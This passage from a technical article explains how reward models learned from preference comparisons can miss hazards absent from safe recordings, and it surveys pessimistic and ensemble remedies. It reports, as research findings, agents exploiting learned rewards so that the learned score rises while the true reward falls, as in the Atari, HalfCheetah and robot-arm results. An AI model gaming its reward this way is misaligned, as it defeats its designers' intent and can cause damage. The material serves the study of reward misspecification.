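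More data cannot fix the error. In one example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy chooses actions missing from the log at least 60% of the time, the method may select it even with infinite data. They also assume that the log contains a numerical reward for each action. Comparisons contain less information than numerical rewards, so they have no advantage in this case.

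The absence of pit clips is informative, since the operators presumably had a reason to stay away. The Bradley–Terry likelihood doesn't use this information, because it takes the recorded pairs as given and models only which clip in each pair a person chose.

### Equal-length clips and ending a run early

So far the step weight has been easy to learn because the compared routes had different lengths. If a program cuts the log into clips of equal length, as is common, the number of steps cancels. The second row and column of the covariance matrix then become zero too, and the comparisons leave the step weight undetermined, along with the pit weight. When both clips have $T$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step adds $cT$ to both totals, so it changes none of the predicted choices.

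This shift is harmless if all runs have the same length after training, because every policy gains or loses the same amount. It can be dangerous if a hazard ends the run. Suppose the rover can reach the pit in 2 steps and now gets stuck there, which ends the run. The reward model has a pit weight of zero and happens to subtract 2 points per step instead of 0.5. The safe route to the goal scores 10 − 16 = −6, and driving into the pit scores −4. The optimizer chooses the pit because ending the run early avoids further step penalties. The true total for that run is −51. The optimizer makes the same choice at any step penalty above about 1.67.

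A shift in the other direction can be a problem too. If every step earns a positive reward, the rover avoids the pit because falling in would end the run, but it may avoid the goal for the same reason. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a grid task where changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 has this effect.

A correct penalty for a hazard doesn't always stop the agent from choosing it. In an example from *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), an agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. The reward model gives +1 for the goal and −1 for the irreversible push. The 5-step route with the push totals 0 and the 7-step route without it totals 1, so the agent leaves the box alone. Subtracting 1 from every step fits comparisons between equal-length trajectories just as well, but it changes the totals to −5 and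 −6, so the agent now pushes the box.

A programmer can choose the constant by fixing the average reward. But Frye and Feige point out that someone would have to retune the average for each new task, and that trying different values is a new kind of unsafe exploration. A more common solution is to give every run the same length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the standard method without any fix performed catastrophically in the grid tasks where runs could end early, with both simulated and human choices.

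If every run has a fixed length, a rover that falls into the pit keeps collecting reward at the bottom until time runs out. Ending the run early is no longer an advantage, but the outcome now depends on the score for sitting in a pit, and none of the clips show a rover doing that either.

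## How a later optimizer reaches the hazard

A pit weight of zero causes harm only when an optimizer searches for high scores among routes that nobody recorded. While operators drive the rover, their judgement keeps it out of the pit, and nobody uses the learned reward to pick a route. The reward model could even rank the recordings sensibly, since none of them enters the pit.

### What the search adds

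Let $R$ be a route's true total reward and $\hat R$ its learned total. If $A^*$ is the best route and $\hat A$ is the one the optimizer picks, the regret is

$$R(A^*)-R(\hat A)=\underbrace{R(A^*)-\hat R(A^*)}_{\text{underrating of best route}}+\underbrace{\hat R(\hat A)-R(\hat A)}_{\text{overrating of chosen route}}-\underbrace{\big(\hat R(\hat A)-\hat R(A^*)\big)}_{\text{learned gain}}$$

The reward model correctly scores the rover's safe route at 6, but it scores the short route at 8 when the true total is −42, an overestimate of 50. The optimizer therefore chooses the short route, which scores 2 points higher under the learned reward. The regret, which is the true reward lost by this choice, is 0 + 50 − 2 = 48.

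The formula leaves out errors on all other routes. A reward model could overrate a thousand routes by 50 points each without changing the result, as long as none of them outscored the best route. It could also score the pit at −500 instead of −50, and the rover would still drive around it. But an optimizer picks routes by their learned score, so it tends to pick the overrated ones.

An overrated route can come within reach when the planner gets stronger, the starting position changes, a guard is removed, or a new policy is trained from scratch on an old reward model.

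### A stronger planner

Suppose a planner draws candidate routes at random and executes the one with the highest learned reward. One candidate in a thousand goes straight through the pit, and these routes score higher than all others. With 10 candidates, the planner has a 1% chance of finding such a route. With 1,000 the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. A rover that usually drove safely with a slow computer could therefore wreck itself if given a faster one, even with the same reward model.

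Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a similar pattern with hand-written flawed rewards. As they made the policy's network larger, the flawed reward rose and the true reward fell, sometimes suddenly. Longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true one. Giving the agent finer control over its actions lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed roughly constant.

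*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. The reward may be fitted to people's choices. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. Each choice between two clips provides at most one bit of this information.

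Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount leads to good outcomes. This applies less well to robots. Their example of a harmless untrained policy is a humanoid robot that falls over and lies incapacitated, but for an expensive humanoid the fall itself may be a hazard.

Greater capability can also help. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, compares how well their code does on public and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger language models, though even the strongest had one. *SpecBench* attributes this to stronger models being better at inferring what the tests and written specification are meant to require. But a route planner has only the score and no specification to read, so a more thorough search gives it no information about the pit.

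### A new starting position

The same planner can also become dangerous when the rover starts somewhere else. Suppose the recordings began on open ground with the pit off to one side. Driving through the pit would have been a detour, so even a reward model with a pit weight of zero favours the safe route. If the rover instead starts on the far side of the pit, the shortest route to the goal goes through the pit, and the planner takes that route.

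*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent starts in a different place in testing than in training. The agent moves around a square by choosing a velocity, with a goal region in the lower left and a trap region in the upper right. In training, every run starts in the lower left corner, so the agent rarely gets near the trap. In testing, it starts in the upper right corner and has to go around the trap to reach the goal.

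No people took part, and the experiment used no pairwise choices. A simulated user looked at where each move ended and labelled it good if that was in the goal region, unsafe if it was in the trap, and neutral otherwise. A group of neural networks learned to predict these labels. The learned reward was then

$$\hat r=p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}}+p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

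where each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $R$ is a constant fixed in advance. The networks therefore had to learn where the trap is, but not how bad it is.

Reddy and colleagues compared three sources of moves to label. In the first, a planner maximised the current reward model in the training environment, much as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. In the second, the agent moved at random. In the third, an algorithm called ReQueST composed imaginary trajectories, which could place the agent anywhere, including in the trap. They then tested the reward models on a separate set of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories, with a balanced mix of good, unsafe and neutral moves.

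The reward models trained on real runs recognised none of the unsafe states. Agents using them failed 75% of the time from the new starting position, and none reached the goal. The comparison arm recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The models trained on real runs had also learned to reward moving up and to the right, even past the goal. The trap lay in that direction, so the learned reward steered the agent towards it.

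These results come from three random seeds on a task that Reddy and colleagues describe as a sanity check, set up so that unrestricted imaginary trajectories should do best. The 100% is therefore weak evidence of how ReQueST would do on a harder task. The failure of the other reward models is more informative, because nothing kept their agents out of the trap during training. The trap was far away, and neither random movement nor reward-seeking led the agents there, so they stayed away from it, as careful operators would have.

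Roboticists still treat this as an open problem. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots whose surroundings change after training, warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states outside its training data.

### Removing the guard

While a guard is on, it can hide an error in the reward. If the policy keeps sending the rover towards the pit and the guard keeps stopping it, the rover may get stuck at the edge, but it doesn't fall in. People may want to remove the guard later, because guards can be slow or need information the deployed robot lacks.

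In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of robots with a central guard that projects each unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. They wanted robots that could run without the guard because it needs to know every robot's position and proposed action, and because its calculation for 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. When they trained a policy behind the guard with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then removed the guard, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

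The reward was specified by hand and covered collisions, so it did not cause the failure. One cause was that the guard replaces many different proposals with the same safe action. If a policy proposes flying straight at an obstacle and the guard makes the robot turn, the algorithm can credit the proposal with the result of the turn. The guard also kept near-collision states out of the training data, so the policy got no practice in them.

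Gadipudi and colleagues dealt with this by learning only from the actions the robots executed and by training the policy to copy the guard's corrections in artificial near-collision states. Policies that used only local observations then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without the guard. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

This solution relies on a guard that can calculate the distance to every obstacle. If the guard is a person who knows about the pit, there may be no program to copy. And if the reward has no penalty for the pit, the reward gives the policy no incentive to stay out once the guard is gone, even if it has learned to steer well.

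### A new policy trained on an old reward

A team may want to keep a reward model but replace the policy, for example to use a better learning algorithm. This is risky even if people compared clips throughout training, because they corrected the reward model only where the old policy went, and a new policy may go elsewhere.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them so that new comparisons could not change them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than the original ones, and their learned reward rose dramatically while their game score fell. They saw persistent exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models, since new comparisons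 can otherwise correct a loophole soon after an agent finds it.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) investigated why new policies fail when trained on a learned reward function. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, using 2,000 comparisons, and varied how much the original policy trained between batches of clips. For each amount, they learned ten reward functions and trained five new policies on each. More training between batches improved the original policies but made the new ones perform worse.

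The clips may explain this, since nearly all of them showed good running after 8 million steps of practice, while those made after 1 million covered a wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a new policy that still runs badly. They did not find the same trend in a small grid world, so it may not be general. But if they are right, a reward model trained on recordings from skilled, careful operators could have the same weakness, even far from any hazard.

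Another of their experiments more closely resembles the rover's situation. In a 20-by-20 grid, a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policies mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outside room. Single reward networks then wrongly gave some outside cells high scores. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, which made extreme scores less likely, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

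There is similar evidence from a real robot arm. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) used the frozen reward model Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on three tasks. On cup stacking, the policy's successes fell from 9 in 20 trials to 1 in 20 after training, even though the training reward also included a person's judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before any cup moved.

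Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then fine-tuned Robometer on five or ten trajectories per task, mostly failures, which they collected in four ways. The average success rate over the three tasks was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned ones.

The cup experiment resembles the rover case only loosely. It adjusted an existing policy instead of training one from scratch, and its failures were failed tasks, not hazards. Robometer's original training data also included failed attempts, so a reward model trained only on safe recordings would start with less information.

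### Low error and high regret

All these cases involve a reward model that fits its data well and a policy that does badly. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error–regret mismatch and work out when it can happen. They describe the training data by a distribution $D$ over pairs of states and actions. A reward model has low error if its average error on those pairs, as a fraction of the true reward's range, is at most some small number $\epsilon$:

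$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|}{\text{range of } r}\right]\le\epsilon$$

They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$. Because "safe" refers to this guarantee rather than to the behaviour recorded, recordings of safe behaviour can easily be an unsafe distribution.

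They start with an encouraging result. If $D$ gives every state–action pair some probability, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of }J}{\text{range of }r}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The important term is $\min D(s,a)$, the probability of the rarest pair in the data. Suppose that probability is one in a million and we want regret below 0.1. The two fractions multiply to at most about 0.71, so the average error has to be below 0.00000007. The condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, so it can't be relaxed much. If the data contain no examples of driving into the pit, the minimum is zero and there is no guarantee at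 any error level.

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the negative result is that the data make a mismatch possible if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the pairs it uses make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that is accurate on all other pairs but gives very high rewards to the ones this bad policy uses. Those pairs are so rare that the average error stays below $\epsilon$, yet the bad policy scores best under the model. Fluri and colleagues show that the negative results also apply to reward models trained on comparisons.

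The condition counts all the pairs a bad policy uses, including harmless ones. If the rover's short route starts along a well-recorded stretch of ground, those pairs may make up more than $\epsilon$ of the data. The theorem then no longer applies, but the rover can still drive into the pit. With correct weights for the goal and the steps but a pit weight of zero, the reward model has no error on the recordings, and its regret is 48 points.

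Collecting more varied data reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and there are 100 bad policies that share no state–action pairs. At least one of them must then receive no more than 1% of the data, and Fluri and colleagues prove that every data distribution permits high regret in this case. This requires many possible actions, since the bad policies must differ from the first move. They also derive an exact test for whether a distribution is safe, but computing it requires the true reward, which the reward model is supposed to supply.

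Many systems don't maximise the learned reward alone. They subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, a technique called regularisation, which can also serve as a remedy. With full coverage, low enough error and a reference policy that leaves room for improvement, Fluri and colleagues guarantee that the new policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But they also prove that a mismatch remains possible if the pairs used by a worst-case policy make up no more than

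$$\frac{\epsilon}{1+C}$$

of the data. $C$ is a finite number that depends on the environment, the penalty and the regret limit. If careful operators avoided all of those pairs, their share is zero, and the condition holds whatever the strength of the penalty.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one low-error reward model leads to a bad policy, whether or not training would produce that model. In a summary, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how much the theorems explain failures in practice. The difference matters a lot for regularised systems, because the proofs can use reward models that assign enormous rewards to unrecorded behaviour. In the rover example, the pit route leads by only 2 learned points, so a modest penalty for leaving familiar routes would be enough to stop the optimizer from choosing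 it.

### What a held-out test set can reveal

Ordinary testing catches overfitting and many other mistakes in a reward model before anyone uses it. The usual method is to set aside some of the comparisons, train the model on the rest and check how well it predicts the ones it hasn't seen.

Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons can't catch the missing pit penalty, because those comparisons come from the same safe recordings. The pit weight has no effect on predictions about such pairs, so it can't affect the test score, however large the test set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the original data don't guarantee good behaviour once a policy has shifted to outputs that were rare or absent in that data.

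Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head, found the same problem in two other simulated tasks. In one, an arm reaches for a target, and in the other, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between trajectories that were absent from the training data but came from the same process. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward:

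| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reaching | 96.6% | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In both tasks the learned reward was higher for the policy that failed, so the optimizer was working correctly. The reaching arm folded up and spun at speeds far beyond those in the training data, where faster joint movement went with slightly higher reward. The reward model could correctly rank a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a high score to a folded arm that was also spinning.

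Higher test accuracy didn't reliably lead to better policies either. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also learned rewards from preferences with added errors. These rewards were closer to the true reward on the training data than ones learned from error-free preferences, but further from it on the states that the optimized policies visited.

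The objection is stronger if the test set includes bad behaviour. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three robot reward models with people's judgements of real robot videos. When ranking pairs of attempts, the models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl with the lid, and all three models still gave it high rewards.

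A test like this needs recordings of the bad behaviour. Tian and colleagues point out that with only positive examples, it is extremely hard to calibrate a reward model's false positive rate, which is how often it scores bad behaviour as good. A team that has kept its rover out of every pit has no clips to measure how often the model would score driving into one as good.

Even when the test set includes failures, a reward model's score is only a rough guide to how well the robot will do after training. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested their reward models on 250 labelled robot attempts, many of them incomplete or failed, and compared the scores with the robot's performance after training. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the correlation was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The worst case, the original Robometer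 on cup stacking, did score poorly on both measures.

A more direct check is to test the reward model on what the optimizer produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's. McKinney and colleagues recommend routinely training new policies on the frozen reward as part of evaluation. For the rover, someone could train a policy in simulation and watch where it drives. If the simulator includes the pit, the fault would probably show up in the first few runs. But if its builders used only the safe recordings, the simulated ground might be flat where the pit should be.

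## Pessimistic reward estimates

The rover drives into the pit because its optimizer treats the fitted pit weight of zero as certain, although weights of −50 and +50 fit people's choices equally well. A pessimistic estimate gives each route a score at the low end of the range consistent with those choices. Routes over well-recorded ground keep roughly their fitted scores, while a route through an unrecorded pit scores badly. This remedy is natural to try first because it needs no new recordings. But it works only if the program can identify which of its scores are unreliable, which is easy with the rover's three weights and much harder with a neural network.

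### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Maximum likelihood is the statistical name for the ordinary way of fitting a reward model. The pessimistic version has four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat w$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss.
2. Build a confidence set, which contains all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons.
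3. Score each policy using whichever weights in the set are worst for it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case score.

The confidence set uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_D$, which summarises how the compared trajectories differed:

$$\mathcal W=\Big\{w:\ \|w\|\le B,\ \ \sqrt{(w-\hat w)^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)(w-\hat w)}\le f\Big\}$$

Here $B$ is a cap on the overall size of the weights, and $f$ is the radius of the set, which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The small positive number $\lambda$ keeps the later formulas defined when some feature never varied. If $\Phi(\pi)$ is the list of feature totals that policy $\pi$ collects on average, its pessimistic score is

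$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{w\in\mathcal W}\ w\cdot\big(\Phi(\pi)-v\big)$$

The reference vector $v$ is a fixed list of feature totals to compare against, and for now it can be zero. If the cap $B$ plays no part, the minimum works out to

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat w\cdot(\Phi(\pi)-v)-f\sqrt{(\Phi(\pi)-v)^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}(\Phi(\pi)-v)}$$

The first term is the ordinary learned score. The second is a penalty, which is large for policies that depend on features the comparisons rarely varied.

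Suppose the rover's comparisons have settled the goal weight at 10 and the step weight at −0.5. They contain no information about the pit, so only the cap limits its weight. With $B=51$, the pit weight can be anywhere from about −50 to +50. The safe route never touches the pit and scores 6 regardless. The short route scores 10 − 2 − 50 = −42 at worst, so the rover takes the safe route. (This example drops a condition of Zhu and colleagues that the weights sum to zero, since the goal and step weights would then determine the pit weight by arithmetic.)

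Whether the rover avoids the pit depends on the cap. If a programmer allowed only weights between −1 and +1, the short route's worst score would be 7, and the rover would take it. To keep the rover off the short route, the range has to extend below −2 if that route is certain to end in a pit, and below −20 if the chance is only 10%. The programmer has to guess how bad an unfamiliar thing could be, but doesn't have to know about pits in particular.

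### Choosing a reference point

Comparisons show only how trajectories differ, which can make a worst-case method too cautious. Suppose every recorded route reaches the goal. The goal then cancels out of all the comparisons, so its weight could also be anywhere from −50 to +50. With $v$ at zero, the safe route's worst score is −50 − 4 = −54. Standing still collects no features and scores 0, so the rover stays where it is.

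Setting $v$ to the feature totals of a familiar route solves this. If $v$ is the safe route's totals, $(1,8,0)$, that route scores 0 because subtracting $v$ from its totals leaves zero. Standing still scores −46 at worst, since it gives up a goal that might be worth 50. The short route scores −48 at worst, so the rover takes the safe route.

Subtracting the same reference feature vector from every policy's feature vector changes the penalties, but not how the policies rank under any single set of weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that the subtraction cancels as much of the uncertainty as possible. The reference also determines what the robot falls back on. A policy that matches the reference always scores 0, so the optimizer replaces it only with a policy that does at least as well under every set of weights in the confidence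 set.

### What the guarantee requires

Regret is the amount by which the estimate underrates the best route, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen route, minus the learned gain (the chosen route's estimated score minus the best route's). If the confidence set contains the true weights, a worst-case score can't overrate any route, so the second term is at most zero. The learned gain can't be negative, because the optimizer picks the route with the highest estimated score. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the estimate underrates the best route. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe this as a general lesson about optimizing lower confidence bounds.

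For the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{regret}\le 2f\sqrt{(\Phi(\pi^*)-v)^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}(\Phi(\pi^*)-v)}$$

$$f=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ depends on how large rewards can be. The square root in the first formula measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. If they cover it well and $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

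The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not on how well they cover the pit or any other policy. It therefore needs only what theorists call single-policy coverage, meaning enough data on the best policy. Guarantees for an optimizer that trusts the fitted weights need all-policy coverage, meaning enough data on every policy it might choose, including terrible ones. Jiang and Xie measure coverage by comparing how often a policy visits a state–action pair with how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 10. They note that the worst ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there can be about a million paths, and at least one must make up no more than a millionth of the data.

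Single-policy coverage requires only recordings of the rover taking the safe route, which careful operators can supply, whereas all-policy coverage would also require recordings of it driving into the pit. This weaker requirement is the best argument for pessimism on a machine that must not be damaged.

The guarantee is weak in practice because $\kappa$ falls exponentially as the largest possible reward grows. If rewards can reach 50, $\kappa$ is about $2\times10^{-22}$, and it would take something like $10^{43}$ comparisons to make the bound useful. A programmer would therefore have to give up the guarantee and set the radius by hand, as most users of SafeOpt do. The version for whole trajectories also assumes that the result of each action is known, so the penalty leaves out uncertainty about results, such as whether a rover will slip on wet clay.

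### An example with four actions

Zhu and colleagues give a small example where ordinary fitting can fail but pessimism succeeds. The example has four actions with no later consequences, and the true weights are $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. No action uses the third feature.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

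All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between actions 1 and 2. Those two actions differ only in the second feature, so these comparisons determine the second weight more precisely as $n$ grows. The remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first weight. Action 3 is better by 1 point, but the judge picks action 2 with probability 0.27. When the judge picks action 2, the fitted first weight is positive, so action 1 or 2 looks best. Choosing either loses at least 1 point compared with action 4.

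Zhu and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.26, the chance of the misleading answer rounded down slightly, and by 0.5 for a condition on the other comparisons. The product is 0.13, so the expected loss is above 0.1. The theorem covers every $n$ above 1, although this step of the proof assumes $n$ above 500. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because there is still only one comparison about the first weight.

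The pessimistic method gives actions 1 and 2 a penalty that stays constant as $n$ grows. The radius $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the first feature varies in only one comparison out of $n$, which multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt n$. Action 4 depends only on the second weight, so its penalty shrinks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with between 10 and 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The pessimistic method's regret fell towards zero, while ordinary fitting kept selecting poor actions even as its error on the compared actions fell.

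The rover has no comparisons at all involving the pit, so its ordinary estimate doesn't even need an unlucky answer to go wrong.

### Why averaging over the range doesn't help

A planner could average over the whole range of weights instead of using the worst one. If the pit weight is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and +50, its average is zero. The short route then averages 8, and the rover crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note more generally that maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions gives the same plan as maximising their average. Being uncertain therefore doesn't protect the rover unless the planner penalises uncertainty.

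Averaging can work if the range of weights is skewed towards negative values. With weights between −50 and 0, the pit weight averages −25, the short route averages −17, and the rover stays out of the pit. But this requires knowing in advance that the unfamiliar feature is more likely to be bad than good.

### Inverse reward design in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied worst-case planning to rewards that a designer writes by hand. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the designer's reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the world where they test them. If $\tilde w$ are the designer's weights and $\tilde\Phi$ are the average feature totals of the behaviour they produce in that world, then

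$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\Phi\big)$$

where $w^*$ are the true weights and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at the job. A program then uses Bayes' rule to estimate which true weights are likely. The test world contains no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\Phi$ is zero and the distribution for the lava weight stays as wide as it was at the start.

The robot draws a sample of weights $w_1,w_2,\dots$ from this distribution and plans for the worst of them. It can look for the worst weights for a whole route, or separately at each step:

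$$\max_A\min_i\ w_i\cdot\Phi(A)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_A\sum_t\min_i\ w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

The difference matters when a route crosses two unfamiliar things. Suppose the rover has drawn only two samples. One gives the pit −50 and an oil patch +50, and the other gives the reverse. Over a whole route that crosses both, each sample adds up to zero, so the route gets no penalty. If the rover instead takes the worse value at each step, the penalties add up to −100. In a preliminary test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suggest that it works better because each kind of ground can be penalised by a different sample, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that penalises every kind.

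They also needed a reference point, and compared three options. Using the starting state makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using the average features from the training world makes it try to repeat familiar behaviour. The third option compares each route with all the alternatives. The training average did best, which they attribute to the test maps being similar to the training maps.

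The main experiment used grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four conditions:

- **Unpenalised lava.** The robot has a feature for each type of ground, including lava, but the designer's reward was never tested on lava.
- **Conflicting sensors.** Two sensors agree about the ground in training. In testing, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
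- **Raw observations.** The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, with no lava feature. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- **Classified observations.** A classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on its output.

Robots that took the designer's reward literally often drove onto lava. Worst-case planning reliably avoided it in the first two conditions and did about as well with raw observations. Lava produces different observation values from the other ground, and some of the sampled weights penalise those values, even though nobody told the robot that lava exists. Both methods did much worse in the classified condition, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

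### Hazards that look familiar

The classifier's mistake points to a limit on all these methods. A pessimistic score can penalise only what the features show to be unfamiliar. Suppose the rover has features for the goal, the number of steps and the distance from the pit's edge, but none for being in the pit. In the recordings, a route that passes a metre closer to the edge is always two steps shorter, and people's choices show that the two changes together are worth 1 point.

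The short route crosses the pit at −1 metre and takes 4 steps. The closest recorded route takes 8 steps at 1 metre, so the short route is 2 metres further in and 4 steps shorter, which continues the recorded trend exactly. Every set of weights that fits the choices scores the short route 2 points higher. Because this difference is the same across the whole confidence set, the pessimistic rover still chooses the short route and drives into the pit.

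A route that breaks the trend does get a penalty. An 8-step route that goes 4 metres into the pit is no shorter than the closest recorded one, so its score depends on how much of the value comes from distance and how much from steps. The choices don't determine that split, so the worst-case score is low. Pessimism therefore penalises some routes through the pit but not others, depending on how the programmer chose the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly caution that they don't expect their own method to work well unless the possible reward functions include a reasonable approximation of the true one.

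### Ensembles of reward models

Most current reward models are neural networks, and searching a confidence set over all of a network's weights is rarely practical. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They extend the error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but that bound includes a term that doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons.

A common substitute is an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Where the members disagree, the program treats the score as unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three established ways to combine the scores, from work on language models:

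- Take the average of the members.
- Take the lowest score that any member gives.
- Take the average and subtract a multiple of the variance between members.

Averaging the ensemble's estimates can be enough when its members make different mistakes. In the grid experiment by McKinney and colleagues, averaging five networks cancelled the wrongly high scores that single networks gave some cells. The other two rules are more cautious than the average, but only to the extent that the members disagree.

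The members of the rover's ensemble may disagree very little about the pit. If they have all learned to give it a weight near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between members, the short route's average score is 8. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers it to 7.8, still above the safe route's 6. The rover would avoid the pit only if the programmer subtracted more than 20 standard deviations, or more than 200 times the variance. A penalty that strong would also rule out many harmless routes.

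The ensemble members may agree because they started with similar weights. In a linear model without a regularizer, training leaves the pit weight at its starting value, so members that all start at zero agree perfectly. If their starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short route's estimated reward to exactly 6. Whether the rover crosses then depends on the spread of the starting weights, which the programmer probably chose to make training run smoothly. A regularizer makes this problem worse by pulling all the members' pit weights towards zero.

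Another common technique is bootstrap resampling, in which each member trains on its own random draw from the comparisons. The members' estimates then differ for weights that depend on a few comparisons, such as the first weight in the four-action example. Resampling adds no variation in their estimates for the pit, because none of the draws contains one.

Networks can also learn the same misleading trend, such as the one that led the feeding robot of Tien and colleagues to move the spoon behind the patient's head. If several networks were trained on the recordings from that study, many would probably extend the trend to positions behind the head, and their agreement would not be evidence that the score was right.

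### Errors that all members share

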